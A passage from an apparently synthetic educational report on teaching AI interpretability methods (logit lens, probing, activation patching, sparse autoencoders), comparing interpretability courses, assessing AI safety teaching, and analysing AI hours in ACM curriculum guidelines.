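A map that passes the random-weights test depends on the model, as a good explanation must, but it can still be wrong. Images with two objects also make a good follow-up lab, because students know where a correct map should point. With an ordinary photo of a camel in the desert, they don't know this and are likely to accept any map that highlights the camel as proof that the model recognised it. The model might instead be using the sand, while the map traces the camel's edges.

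### Reading a transformer with the logit lens

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text and revises it layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

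The logit lens makes the same comparison at a middle layer. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the stored vectors are (1, 2) for "Rome" and (2, 0) for "Paris". The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of".

| State of the last token | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 10: (1, 0.2) | 1.4 | 2 |
| After layer 20: (1, 3) | 7 | 2 |

The lens reads "Paris" at layer 10 and "Rome" at layer 20. The layer 10 reading may be misleading, because the final comparison was trained on vectors from the last layer and earlier vectors may not be in the same format. Students tend to conclude instead that the model first believed the Colosseum was in Paris and then changed its mind. *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture from a course on language models, explains that early readings are often too confident about wrong tokens. The tuned lens reduces this problem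 by training a small correction for each layer.

Minneker gives students three minutes to guess the model's top word at several layers for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compare guesses with a neighbour. The activity works well before a lab because it gives students a prediction to check.

Choosing a prompt for the logit lens takes more care than students expect. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the method on their own questions. The logit lens works best when the answer is a single predictable token, and a stray space at the end of the prompt can change the result. One participant was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co",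 presumably the start of "copilot". The participant was sensibly unsure what this showed about the model in general. A lecturer could ask students to try 20 similar prompts before they conclude that the model is biased.

### Why a probe finds information that a model may not use

If a probe can predict some fact from a model's activations on new examples, the activations carry information about that fact, but the model may not use that information.

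A loan network with two neurons illustrates this. The first neuron computes income minus twice the missed payments, as before. The second outputs 1 for applicants from the north of the city and 0 for everyone else. The network's score is 0.5 times the first activation plus 0 times the second, so replacing a northern applicant's second activation with a southern applicant's doesn't change the score. A probe trained on the two activations still identifies every northern applicant, and a student who ran only the probe might report that the bank's model discriminates by district.

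That replacement is called activation patching. It tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly, whereas a probe doesn't alter the model's calculation. In a real network the information is spread over thousands of neurons, so students can't tell whether it is used by looking for a zero.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To check this, students give each distinct word a fixed random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. If the first probe scores 90% and the second 85%, most of the first probe's success may come from its ability to memorise words. If the second scores 55%, more of that success comes from information in the activations.

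Minneker ranks patching highest as evidence, followed by probes, the logit lens and finally behavioural tests. The ranking helps students who want to know how a model computes something, but it would mislead them about whether to release a product, because a bank that finds wrongful refusals in a behavioural test doesn't need a patching experiment to know it has a problem.

### A patching experiment and its score

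For the lab, students use two prompts that differ in one fact:

1. They run the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and save the activations.
2. They run the corrupted prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. They subtract the logit of "Paris" from the logit of "Rome" in each of the three runs.

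Suppose this logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patching score is

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75

The patch has restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result, but scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a similar formula. For example, a patched difference of 5 gives a score of 1.17, and −3 gives −0.17.

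The same score can have different causes. Here are two patches that both score 0.75:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Patch that brings back "Rome" | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Patch that only suppresses "Paris" | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The last patch may simply have damaged the model's ability to name Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend checking the separate logits, although they still trust the logit difference most. Probabilities can also mislead because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject seemed more important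 when measured by probability than by logit difference. Students should choose their measure before the run and report a second one alongside it.

### What patching can miss

The direction of the copy matters. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a part of the network that depends on two others, A and B:

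| What the network needs | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A student who tries only one direction may therefore conclude that A is irrelevant when it isn't. Real models also contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disrupted component had contributed. At that rate, disrupting a component that normally adds 3 points to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

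Some components also work against the right answer. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0, two components each add 4 points in the clean run, and a third subtracts 4, so the clean difference is 4. Restoring either helpful component alone gives a score of 1, so a student who has found only one of the three components could mistake it for the complete explanation.

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, it can locate components that deal with the person, but it will miss those that detect that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

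The most common mistake in a first lab will probably be misjudging where the model stores a fact. If students copy the whole state of the last token after the last layer, the score is always 1, because the model makes its prediction from that state. The state already contains the results of every earlier layer, so this score doesn't show that the last layer stores the fact about the Colosseum, though students may report that it does. They should patch each layer in turn to find where the score starts to rise, then repeat the experiment with other landmarks. Even then, the result applies only to prompts like those they tried.

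### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as France, cheese and revolution in Minneker's example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these meanings by rebuilding the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features it uses.

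The features that students find depend partly on a penalty the researcher chooses, which students can see by comparing two ways of rebuilding the activation (2, 1). The first uses a single feature with a strength of 1.5 and produces (1.8, 1.1), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The second uses three features with a strength of 1 each and rebuilds the activation exactly. Training minimises the total of the squared error and the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the total is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so training favours the single feature. With a penalty of 0.01, the totals are 0.065 and 0.03, so training favours the three features.

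Training a sparse autoencoder takes too long for most classes, but students can browse existing features on the website Neuronpedia. The usual mistake is to label a feature from its strongest examples alone, such as calling it the "France feature" because they all mention France. Students should test the label by writing ten new sentences, five about France and five about other countries, and predicting which will activate the feature. If it also responds to Belgium, the label is too narrow. Leading researchers have lost some of their enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, so one lab session on them is probably enough.

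### Five courses compared

Most interpretability courses are for graduate students, and they differ mainly in whether students read papers, run methods or do research.

| Course | Weekly work | Final work |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Mechanics, Northeastern | A new method, then an update on the team's project | A research paper |
| Actionable Interpretability, Northeastern | Papers, with assigned roles | A group project |
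| AI Interpretability, Berkeley | One or two papers | A group project, if taken for credit |
| Interpretability of Large Language Models, Tel Aviv | Papers, with coding exercises in the first five weeks | A project presentation |
| Software Project, Saarland | A method with a short lecture, practice and homework | A project with a report and code |

In Neural Mechanics, each team studies how language models represent a concept from a field outside computer science (Northeastern University, 2026). A team includes a doctoral student from that field, computer science students and a mentor from Bau's laboratory. Every week the team applies a new method to the same concept, so students can see when a probe and a patching experiment disagree. The course is the most ambitious of the five designs and the hardest to copy, because few departments have a mentor for every team. Students are also expected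 to know linear algebra, probability, deep learning and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks.

Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is a seminar on making interpretability methods useful. For each paper, one student leads the discussion, another presents the paper's strengths and a third criticises it, a format that any reading-based course could adopt at no cost. The syllabus has a class on results that misled researchers and another on "cautionary results", which includes the saliency map study. It also pairs an article on sparse autoencoders with one claiming that these autoencoders can interpret transformers with random weights, which raises much the same concern as the saliency map study.

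Will Fithian, a statistician at UC Berkeley, runs *AI Interpretability* (2026) as a graduate reading group with a philosopher and a doctoral student. It offers two units of credit to a limited number of participants. Its three parts cover what interpretability claims mean, what the methods can do and what their limits are. A central question is when changing a model's activations explains the model and when it only offers a way to control it. For example, adding a vector might make a chatbot more polite without showing that the chatbot normally uses that vector to be polite. The group suits students who will have to judge other people's claims, but they could finish it without having run an experiment.

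The Tel Aviv course, *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Geva and Gottesman, 2025), is the easiest to borrow from. It publishes its reading list under a licence that allows free reuse and links to coding exercises with solutions, including ones on probing and attention. The exercises assume a background in machine learning and language processing. Lecturers who want to grade them have to change the questions, since students can also find the solutions.

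Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025) is the only one of the five that openly admits bachelor's students. The class spends six meetings on six methods, including the logit lens, patching, probing and sparse autoencoders, and then each student works on a small project until March. Bachelor's students earn 12 credits and are told to expect about as much work as a bachelor's thesis. The instructor asks for effort more than experience and reports that some earlier students published their results. Six short labs followed by a project would be a good model for an undergraduate elective, but a department offering the usual three or four American credits should probably keep the labs and shorten the project.

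Demand may exceed the supply of teachers. Stanford received more than 200 applications for a new interpretability course in spring 2026 and had to limit enrolment because it lacked staff, project mentors and computing resources.

### Tools, costs and upkeep

All the main tools are free, so the costs are mostly the lecturer's time and, for larger models, access to hardware.

| Tool | Use in class | What it requires | State in 2026 |
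|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Read and change activations in Python | A laptop is enough for GPT-2 Small | Version 3.0 came out in April |
| NNsight | The same, on a laptop or a remote model | PyTorch | Recommended by NDIF for remote experiments |
| NDIF | Run large models remotely | A free account and a US affiliation or collaborator | Hosts the models for PatchLens |
| Workbench | Run NDIF experiments in a browser | An NDIF account | Presented as a tool for research and teaching |
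| Transformer Explainer | See the parts of GPT-2 at work | A browser | In use in the PatchLens study |
| PatchLens | Use the logit lens and patching in a browser | A browser and NDIF's models | New |

The update to TransformerLens (2026) affects many existing course notebooks, which load models with a command called HookedTransformer. The command still works in version 3, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version. A lecturer reusing one of these notebooks can record the exact library version it uses, or convert it with the project's migration guide, which shows old and new code side by side.

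The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the National Science Foundation, hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. Lecturers outside the United States can run NNsight on their own machines but need an American collaborator to use NDIF.

Students can program versions of LIME and Shapley values for two or three features themselves, which avoids depending on a package. Bueff and colleagues recommend Google Colab, which runs notebooks in a browser, because differences between students' computers had caused problems in their course. The company Modal donated computing time to every student in the University of Chicago's course on language models.

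GPT-2 is adequate for learning the methods, but students shouldn't assume that today's models work the same way. *NDIF*, an abstract about the project, reports a 40% performance gap on a broad knowledge test between the models researchers commonly analyse and the most advanced systems.

### What a first-year student can do

PatchLens best shows what is possible without transformer mathematics. It displays a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer, and each cell contains the word the logit lens decodes there. Users click on a cell to see other likely words. To patch, they drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's and see whether the final answer changes.

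Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens on adults recruited online who had no formal background in AI. They assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, which teaches the parts of a transformer. In the PatchLens group, 21 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one in the other group. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8.

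The knowledge test at the end was inconclusive. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 and the others 8.66, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.78 points worse to 0.34 better. On six of the nine topics, PatchLens users tended to rate their understanding higher than their scores justified. Students who experiment eagerly may still not understand the model. Lincroft and colleagues suggest testing a sequence in which people learn the parts of a transformer before patching.

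A first-year class could try that order in an hour. The lecturer spends ten minutes explaining that the model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which it revises layer by layer and which can be translated into words at any point. Students then spend ten minutes looking at GPT-2 in Transformer Explainer. Next, they write three prompts with one-word answers and guess the layer at which each answer will appear. For the last 25 minutes, they patch a pair of prompts that the lecturer has tested, including one patch that works and one that does nothing. Without the second, beginners mistake a patch that has no effect for a broken tool.

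Each student hands in one sentence about the result. A good example is "For these two prompts, copying this state at layer 20 changed the answer from Rome to Paris." A broader claim, such as "Layer 20 stores the model's knowledge of geography," would require testing many more prompts and layers than a first-year class has time for.

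## Testing what students learned and judging the evidence on courses

A student who can carefully describe one patching result may still not know what to do when an unfamiliar system fails. Recognising failure modes, planning evaluations and arguing for mitigations are useful skills only if students can apply them to new systems. The test should therefore use a system the class never discussed, because students who have spent three hours on a loan model can answer questions about loans from memory.

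### Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure

Students have 15 minutes to explain what probably went wrong in the following case and how they would find out. A housing association uses a model to pick out urgent repair requests. In tests on last year's requests, which all came through a web form, the model found 94% of the urgent ones. This year half of the urgent requests come through a new phone app, and the model finds 94% of those from the form but only 48% of those from the app, or 71% overall. The form has a box that tenants tick if the repair is urgent, and the model receives the tick along with the text. The app has no such box and cuts off messages after 200 characters.

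A weak answer is: "The model is biased because its training data wasn't diverse. The association should collect more data." A student could write this about almost any failing model without looking at the numbers.

A strong answer is: "The model still works on the web form, so the problem has to do with the app. The model may rely on the tick, or it may need the text that the app cuts off. I would take 200 urgent requests from the form and remove only the tick, then put the tick back and shorten the text. If one of these changes brings the result down to about 48%, that change is probably the cause." The student doesn't have to guess which explanation is right, since the case fits both.

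### Planning an evaluation

A railway company wants to release a chatbot that tells passengers whether a station has step-free access. Its staff have time to check 300 answers. Students decide what to test and what result should stop the release.

A weak answer would be to ask 300 questions about stations and release the chatbot if at least 95% of the answers are right. This allows 15 wrong answers. If only 30 questions are about stations without step-free access, all 15 errors could be among them, and the chatbot would pass despite misleading wheelchair users on half of those questions.

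A student giving a strong answer might write, "The worst error is telling a wheelchair user that a station has step-free access when it doesn't. I would ask 150 questions about stations without step-free access and 150 about stations with it, in the words passengers use when they write to the company. I would stop the release if there were a single false yes. Even with none, the true rate of false yeses could be up to about 2%, and the test doesn't cover a lift that broke this morning." The 2% comes from the rule of three, 3/150.

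### Arguing for a mitigation

Suppose the staff run this test and find that six of 150 answers, or 4%, give false assurances. Students choose a fix and defend it to a manager who worries about the cost.

Students asked how to prevent a harm often give a weak answer that says only that it should not happen, such as "The chatbot should not give wrong information about access." In the assignment for the AI Policy Module, Weichert and colleagues asked 18 groups to propose a policy that would prevent a harm they had found in a model. Many groups wrote little more than that the model should not produce such a response. Weichert and colleagues partly attributed this to their own brief instructions, so a lecturer should explicitly ask how the fix would work.

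A strong answer would be, "When a passenger asks about access, the program should show the entry from the company's station database instead of the model's answer. That takes a few days of programming, which is much cheaper than having staff check every reply. If the program misses one access question in 20, the model will still answer it, so false assurances would fall from 4% to about 0.2%. The database may be out of date, so the reply should show when staff last updated it. I would then repeat the test with new questions."

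### A rubric for all three tasks

| Points | Diagnosis | Evaluation plan | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relevant failure | No test | No change to the system |
| 1 | Names a failure that would fit almost any case | Says only to test more or to reach a certain accuracy | Repeats the goal |
| 2 | Supports one explanation with details of the case | Says which inputs to test and how to mark the answers | Explains how the change would reduce the harm |
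| 3 | Also gives a rival explanation and a test that separates the two | Also sets the pass mark in advance and says what a pass leaves unknown | Also weighs the cost, names the remaining risk and plans a retest |

The points follow the scale in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, in which Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari marked students' essays on AI ethics from 0 (no mention) to 3 (complex analysis). When two people marked the same essays, they gave the same score about three quarters of the time on average, but only about half the time for comments on fairness, which the researchers then left out of their analysis. The rubric above should cause fewer disagreements because it is easier to check whether an answer contains a second explanation than whether it is "complex". Two markers should still compare their scores on about 20 answers before they mark the rest.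 *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a proposal for updating computing courses, recommends such a session every term.

Students should see the rubric before they start. In the evaluation of Harvard's AI safety course, feedback on students' work was the only one of the five general items to score below the department's average (3.59 against 3.68).

### When students can use AI

A current language model can probably write a strong answer to any of these tasks. According to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), such models can complete most assignments in an introductory AI course. A lecturer therefore needs to know both what students can do alone and what they can do with AI.

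The diagnosis task suits a supervised test on paper. For the other two tasks, students can use AI at home and then answer questions about their work. *The Capability Ladder* suggests a similar arrangement for teaching beginners to program. Students may have AI write the first draft, but they hand in a log of their prompts, explain two of the AI's errors, write their own tests and debug a program live. The log is the weakest of these safeguards because students can edit it before handing it in.

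For a safety course, the live part can take five minutes per student. The lecturer changes one fact, such as adding Polish to the languages the railway chatbot must answer in, and asks what would change in the student's plan. Questioning 120 students takes ten hours. If that is too long, the lecturer can warn everyone that they might be called in, then question a random quarter of the class, which takes two and a half hours.

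Lecturers can also mark students' criticism of an AI's answer. They might hand out a fluent diagnosis claiming that the repair model got worse at reading web forms, and students have to notice that it still scores 94% on that task.

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell that went from having no policy on AI in 2023 to requiring its use in 2026. Its students endorsed rules for their instructor, including that he must complete any AI-generated assignment himself before setting it. This is a good habit for case studies, since one written by AI may contain a contradiction. The lecturer should also give the task to a current model and mark its answer. If the answer earns full points, a student's work on the same task at home is weak evidence of what the student learned.

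Group projects raise a similar problem even without AI. *Integrating Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Syllabus in University* (Awuor, 2026) describes a course at Kisii University in Kenya in which most groups of five relied on one or two stronger programmers. The project counted for only 10% of the grade and the final exam for 70%, so students gave the project little attention. A lecturer who wants evidence about each student needs an individual task that counts for enough of the grade that students take it seriously.

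### What six courses measured

Few courses have tested their students in this way. Most published evaluations relied on students' opinions of the course or of their own abilities, and only two of the six below looked at students' work.

| Source and course | Method | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, AI safety | Survey at the end | 19 of 35 students | 84.2% satisfied |
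| Harvard, AI safety research | University survey at the end | 44 of 65, of whom 35 gave an overall rating | 4.43 out of 5 (department 3.99) |
| Weichert and colleagues, AI Policy Module | Surveys before and after | 44 before, 30 after | 6 of 14 answers changed |
| Biswas and colleagues, AI literacy | Survey at the end about both "before" and "now" | About 150 of 788 people who signed up | Self-ratings up by 0.97 to 1.37 points out of 5 |
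| Jayapal and colleagues, ethics in machine learning | Surveys and essays before and after | 33 of 86 did both | Attitudes unchanged, essays slightly deeper |
| Awuor, ethics in an AI course | Surveys before and after, plus projects | 135 students, 26 projects | 98% familiar with AI ethics, about 45% of projects inadequate |

### Students who don't answer

Tan and colleagues taught their course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology as a graduate elective, also open to exchange students. It ran for seven weekly blocks of three and a half hours and involved no coding. Of the 35 students in the class, 19 answered the voluntary survey, and 16 of those 19 (84.2%) were satisfied. The satisfaction rate for the whole class could be anywhere from 46%, if all the students who didn't answer were dissatisfied, to 91%, if they were all satisfied.

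The true figure could be anywhere between 46% and 91%, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about the students who did not answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer.

Harvard's result is more convincing. The 35 overall ratings average 4.43, so the 30 students who gave none would have had to average about 3.5 to bring the class down to the department's 3.99. That is possible, but it would mean they liked the course much less than their classmates did. The department's average also leaves out students who gave no rating. The staff selected the Harvard students partly for their interest in the subject, so their ratings may not predict how students in a required course would react.

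At the University of Texas, the survey counted towards the grade of the 132 undergraduates who took the literacy course for credit. Biswas and colleagues report that undergraduates supplied 70% of the 145 responses, or about 100. The other 44 or so came from about 7% of the more than 650 people who had signed up without credit. Attendance at the live lectures fell from 387 in the first week to 170 later on. The reported gains are therefore mainly those of undergraduates, and they provide very little evidence about the staff and other auditors who stopped attending.

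### What students say about themselves

Even if everyone answers, a survey may measure something other than learning. At Shibaura, 84.2% of the 19 respondents said that they had at least "somewhat achieved" the course's aim in ethics and safety reasoning, and two chose "not at all achieved". Tan and colleagues describe this as a gain, but the question did not measure change, so a student who could already reason well about safety would have given the same answer. One of the seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, which is good evidence about that group's work but not about the other six.

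The Texas survey did ask about change. At the end of the course, participants rated statements such as "I can evaluate news stories about AI" twice, once for themselves before the course and once for now. This avoids a known problem with ordinary surveys, where beginners overrate themselves because they don't yet know what they are missing. But people who have just spent 14 weeks on a course have a reason to remember knowing less than they did, which can inflate the difference between the two ratings.

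In Awuor's study, the share of students who said they were familiar with ethics in AI rose from 44% to 98%, but only 55% said they could apply the principles in a project. About the same share of the projects did apply them adequately. Answers to the more specific question were therefore much closer to the students' performance, at least for the class as a whole. The projects are also an imperfect measure, since students had little reason to work hard on them.

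Jayapal and colleagues asked students in a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder to rate 28 statements about AI ethics and write about three cases. They found no significant correlation between the students' attitudes and the depth of their essays. A student may sincerely agree that designers should consider harm and still have nothing specific to say about a given system. Confidence can also be a poor guide to performance, as it was in the PatchLens study.

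### Change without a comparison group

Of the six courses, Colorado's comes closest to testing whether students can diagnose problems. One of its three cases describes a model that estimates lung damage from COVID-19. The model was trained on X-rays from one private hospital, and radiologists in many other places will use it. Students had to say what concerned them. A good answer would mention distribution shift, though the question doesn't use the term.

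The instructor had built ethics into four homework assignments, two lectures and a team project. By the end of the course, the average depth of students' comments had risen from 1.40 to 1.60 on the scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to one comment in five moving up a level. Among the 33 students who wrote both sets of essays, the average gain was 0.29. The number of themes they raised hardly changed. Attitudes didn't change significantly either, but one of the four attitude scores started at 2.5 out of 3 and had little room to rise.

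The gain in depth is encouraging, but the course may not have caused it. Students answered the same questions twice, so they had time to think about them in between. The researchers also couldn't tell who had used generative AI for the essays. If more students used it in May than in January 2024, the essays could have become deeper without anyone learning more about ethics.

The results of the AI Policy Module are harder to interpret because fewer students answered the second survey. Average worry about current AI rose from 3.66 among 44 students to 4.10 among 30. If those 30 had all answered the first survey, and the 14 who did not answer the second had averaged 2.7 on the first, the 30 would already have averaged 4.10 before the module. Weichert and colleagues could have ruled this out by matching each student's two surveys. Students reported being better able to discuss AI regulation (3.50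 to 3.80), but their confidence in applying ethical principles to their own work was not among the six answers that changed significantly.

Some evaluations use different measures before and after a course. *The World of AI* (2025), about a course for first-year engineers, reports that scores for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5, but the first score comes from a survey before the course and the second from marks for the final presentation. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) handles this problem better. The tests before and after one of its courses covered different content, and the paper states that they can't be used to calculate what students gained.

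Matched surveys would still not account for what students learn outside the course. Students surveyed in June 2026 and again in September would have heard about the Hugging Face incident in between, whether or not they took a course. For this kind of reason, *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) says that its before-and-after ratings, collected without a comparison group, are not causal evidence.

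The nearest thing to a proper comparison is a 2022 study of two ethics modules in a programming course at the University of Toronto. The study, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, found that students became more interested in ethical issues and more confident in dealing with them. According to *Notes on*, a reader's summary of the study, 217 students took the modules and 624 formed the comparison group. Students were not randomly assigned to the groups, the groups differed in their demographics, and the results were again self-reported. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) also found positive results at Northeastern University, but warns that such modules have spread faster than the evidence for them.

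In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, the Toronto researchers Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) also studied whether the modules had helped students recognise and handle ethical issues on work placements. The results suggest that they can, although the researchers want further assessment. Whether teaching helps students at work is a better question than whether they enjoyed a class, and nobody seems to have asked it about AI safety.

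### A study that one department could run

No published study of an AI safety or interpretability course seems to have combined tests before and after the course, a comparison group, a test on an unfamiliar failure and a follow-up months later. Tan and colleagues plan to add tests before and after their course and to have the reports marked with a rubric, but they don't mention a comparison group. A department with 120 students in a required course could do all four in a year.

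1. The lecturer draws lots to put 60 students in the safety module and 60 in a comparison group, which spends the same three hours on ordinary software testing.
2. Before the module, every student does a supervised 40-minute test with one diagnosis, one evaluation plan and one mitigation, for a total of 0 to 9 points.
3. Afterwards they take a second test about a different system. Half of each group gets the housing and railway cases first and the new cases second, and the other half gets them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty can't look like learning.
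4. Markers see the answers in random order, without names, groups or dates.
5. Six months later, all the students take a third test during a class in another required course.

The comparison group takes the safety module after the third test, so that at six months there is still a group that hasn't taken it. The department also needs its research ethics board's approval and the students' consent to use their answers.

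This is worth doing only if the expected effect is large enough to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the average scores of two groups of 60 has a standard error of 2 × √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.37. A study has about a four in five chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times that large, or about 1 point out of 9, which is equivalent to each student improving one of the three answers by a level. If a class the size of Shibaura's were split in two, the difference would have to be about 1.9 points, so small courses would do better to share a test and combine their results. Adjusting for each student's first score would make the study somewhat more sensitive.

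The main work is marking, which takes 30 hours for 360 tests at five minutes each. If the timetable rules out random assignment, the department can compare two existing sections, but a better teacher or a bad time slot could explain the result. Repeating the study the next year with the sections' roles reversed would help rule out these explanations.

The six-month test could also check whether students look for failures when nobody tells them to. Before handing out the cases, the lecturer gives everyone a short report on a model that is right 86% of the time, along with a file of its results that includes each person's age group. Students have 20 minutes to say whether they would approve the model. The markers count how many in each group of students split the results by age.

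## How far curricula have changed

A department can test its own students, but judging how far computer science degrees in general have changed means relying on documents. Guidelines show what professional societies recommend, degree requirements show what students must take, course listings show what universities offer, and enrolment figures show how many students take each course. These sources can give different pictures of change. A university might list a new safety elective that 20 students choose, or add a lecture on failures to a required course without changing its title.

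### AI hours in the 2013 and 2023 guidelines

CS2023, the latest curriculum guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and its partners, sorts topics into three groups. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines CS Core topics as those every computer science graduate must know. Knowledge area (KA) Core topics are for more in-depth study, and non-core topics are electives. *Body of Knowledge* lists 270 CS Core hours, including 12 for AI (4.4%), 55 for mathematics and statistics, 43 for software development fundamentals, 18 for society, ethics and the profession, and 6 for security.

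The previous guidelines, CS2013, divided the core into a first tier of topics that every degree should cover and a second tier of which a degree should cover 90% to 100%, with 80% as the minimum. According to the *CS2013 final report*, AI, then called intelligent systems, had no hours in the first tier and ten in the second. That was 3.2% of the 308 core hours. The guidelines of 2001 and 2008 had also given AI ten hours. Muzny and colleagues write that CS2013 gave AI no core hours, but this is true only of the first tier.

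Even so, a department could have followed CS2013 without teaching any AI. The ten hours on AI were in the second tier, which had 143 hours, so a degree that dropped them would still have covered 93% of that tier. CS2023 calls for every degree to cover the whole CS Core, so a department following it can't leave out AI. That is a bigger change than the increase in AI hours from ten to 12.

| Core hours | CS2013 | CS2023 |
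|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 |
| Search | 4 | 2, plus 3 counted under algorithms |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 1, plus 1 counted under mathematics |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 |
| Applications and societal impact | None | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 12, plus 4 counted elsewhere |

Machine learning has twice as many hours as in 2013. The effects of AI on society have become a core subject, whereas ACM's 2013 chapter, *AI*, listed philosophical and ethical issues as an elective topic.

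### Safety, robustness and explainability in CS2023

The AI chapter of CS2023, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, includes some of what a beginner's safety unit would cover, though none of its topics is called safety, alignment or robustness.

| Topic in CS2023 | Level |
|---|---|
| Bias in data, algorithms and evaluation | CS Core |
| What a model is doing and where it falls short | CS Core |
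| Shortcomings of language models and image generators | CS Core |
| Trust, explainability and human oversight | CS Core |
| Visualising the features a deep network has learned | KA Core |
| LIME, Shapley values and models that people can read | Non-core |
| Adversarial training | Non-core |

The suggested learning outcomes include describing failure modes of generative models and how these could affect an application, which is close to the first skill that safety courses teach. They also include explaining what can go wrong when someone evaluates a model. A lecturer could cite either outcome to justify adding a safety exercise to a required course. However, the list of topics omits distribution shift, reward hacking and prompt injection, so a department could cover the whole list without teaching them.

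Time is also short. The three core hours on applications and societal impact have to cover at least one application of AI, including its data and biases, and an overview of language models and image generators. They also have to cover ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human oversight and regulation, and sustainability. A lecturer who spends an hour on each of the first two topics has an average of ten minutes for each of the other six.

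The chapter recommends teaching these topics alongside technical methods whenever possible, rather than in a separate class. Its outline for a 38-hour AI course spreads four hours on applications and society throughout. ACM's *Computer Science* (2025), the full text of the guidelines, also has a unit on society and ethics in its algorithms chapter. This resembles the thread format and has the same weakness.

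The separate area on society, ethics and the profession has more time, at 18 core hours. ACM's *SEP CS Core* includes ethical theories, professional codes of conduct and the role of culture in how people use technology. These topics help students argue about how a system should behave, but students also need practice in finding out what it does.

Some commenters on a late draft of CS2023 wanted a different change. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) quotes one comment that called the AI section "very archaic" because nearly everything in the field was now deep learning. The commenter wrote that a student who followed it could not get a job in AI. One comment doesn't show what most reviewers thought, but it illustrates how material on building newer models competes for the same 12 hours with material on how they fail.

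CyBOK is a British-led guide to what cyber security professionals should know. Its *Security and Privacy of AI* (2023) covers attacks on models in detail, including poisoned training data and backdoors, as well as defences. It leaves interpretability, explainability and fairness to future versions. A degree based on it would teach students more about attacks than CS2023 does, but little about how to examine a model's internal workings.

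### Whether universities follow the guidelines

Eaton and Epstein, who both worked on the AI chapter of the ACM guidelines, say in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that universities and colleges worldwide use the guidelines. "Use" can mean anything from copying a course outline to checking a finished degree against a list, so this is weak evidence about what students are taught.

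Muzny and colleagues describe a 2026 study that found existing AI courses match the CS2023 guidelines well, but the study relied on counting words and grouping courses with similar names. A word count can show that a syllabus mentions explainability, but not whether the course spends ten minutes or ten hours on it. Some departments also have reasons to depart from the guidelines. Muzny and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which computer scientists familiar with liberal arts colleges argue that no single model curriculum can suit such varied degrees and that each department should adapt the guidelines to its own aims.

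### What AI degrees require

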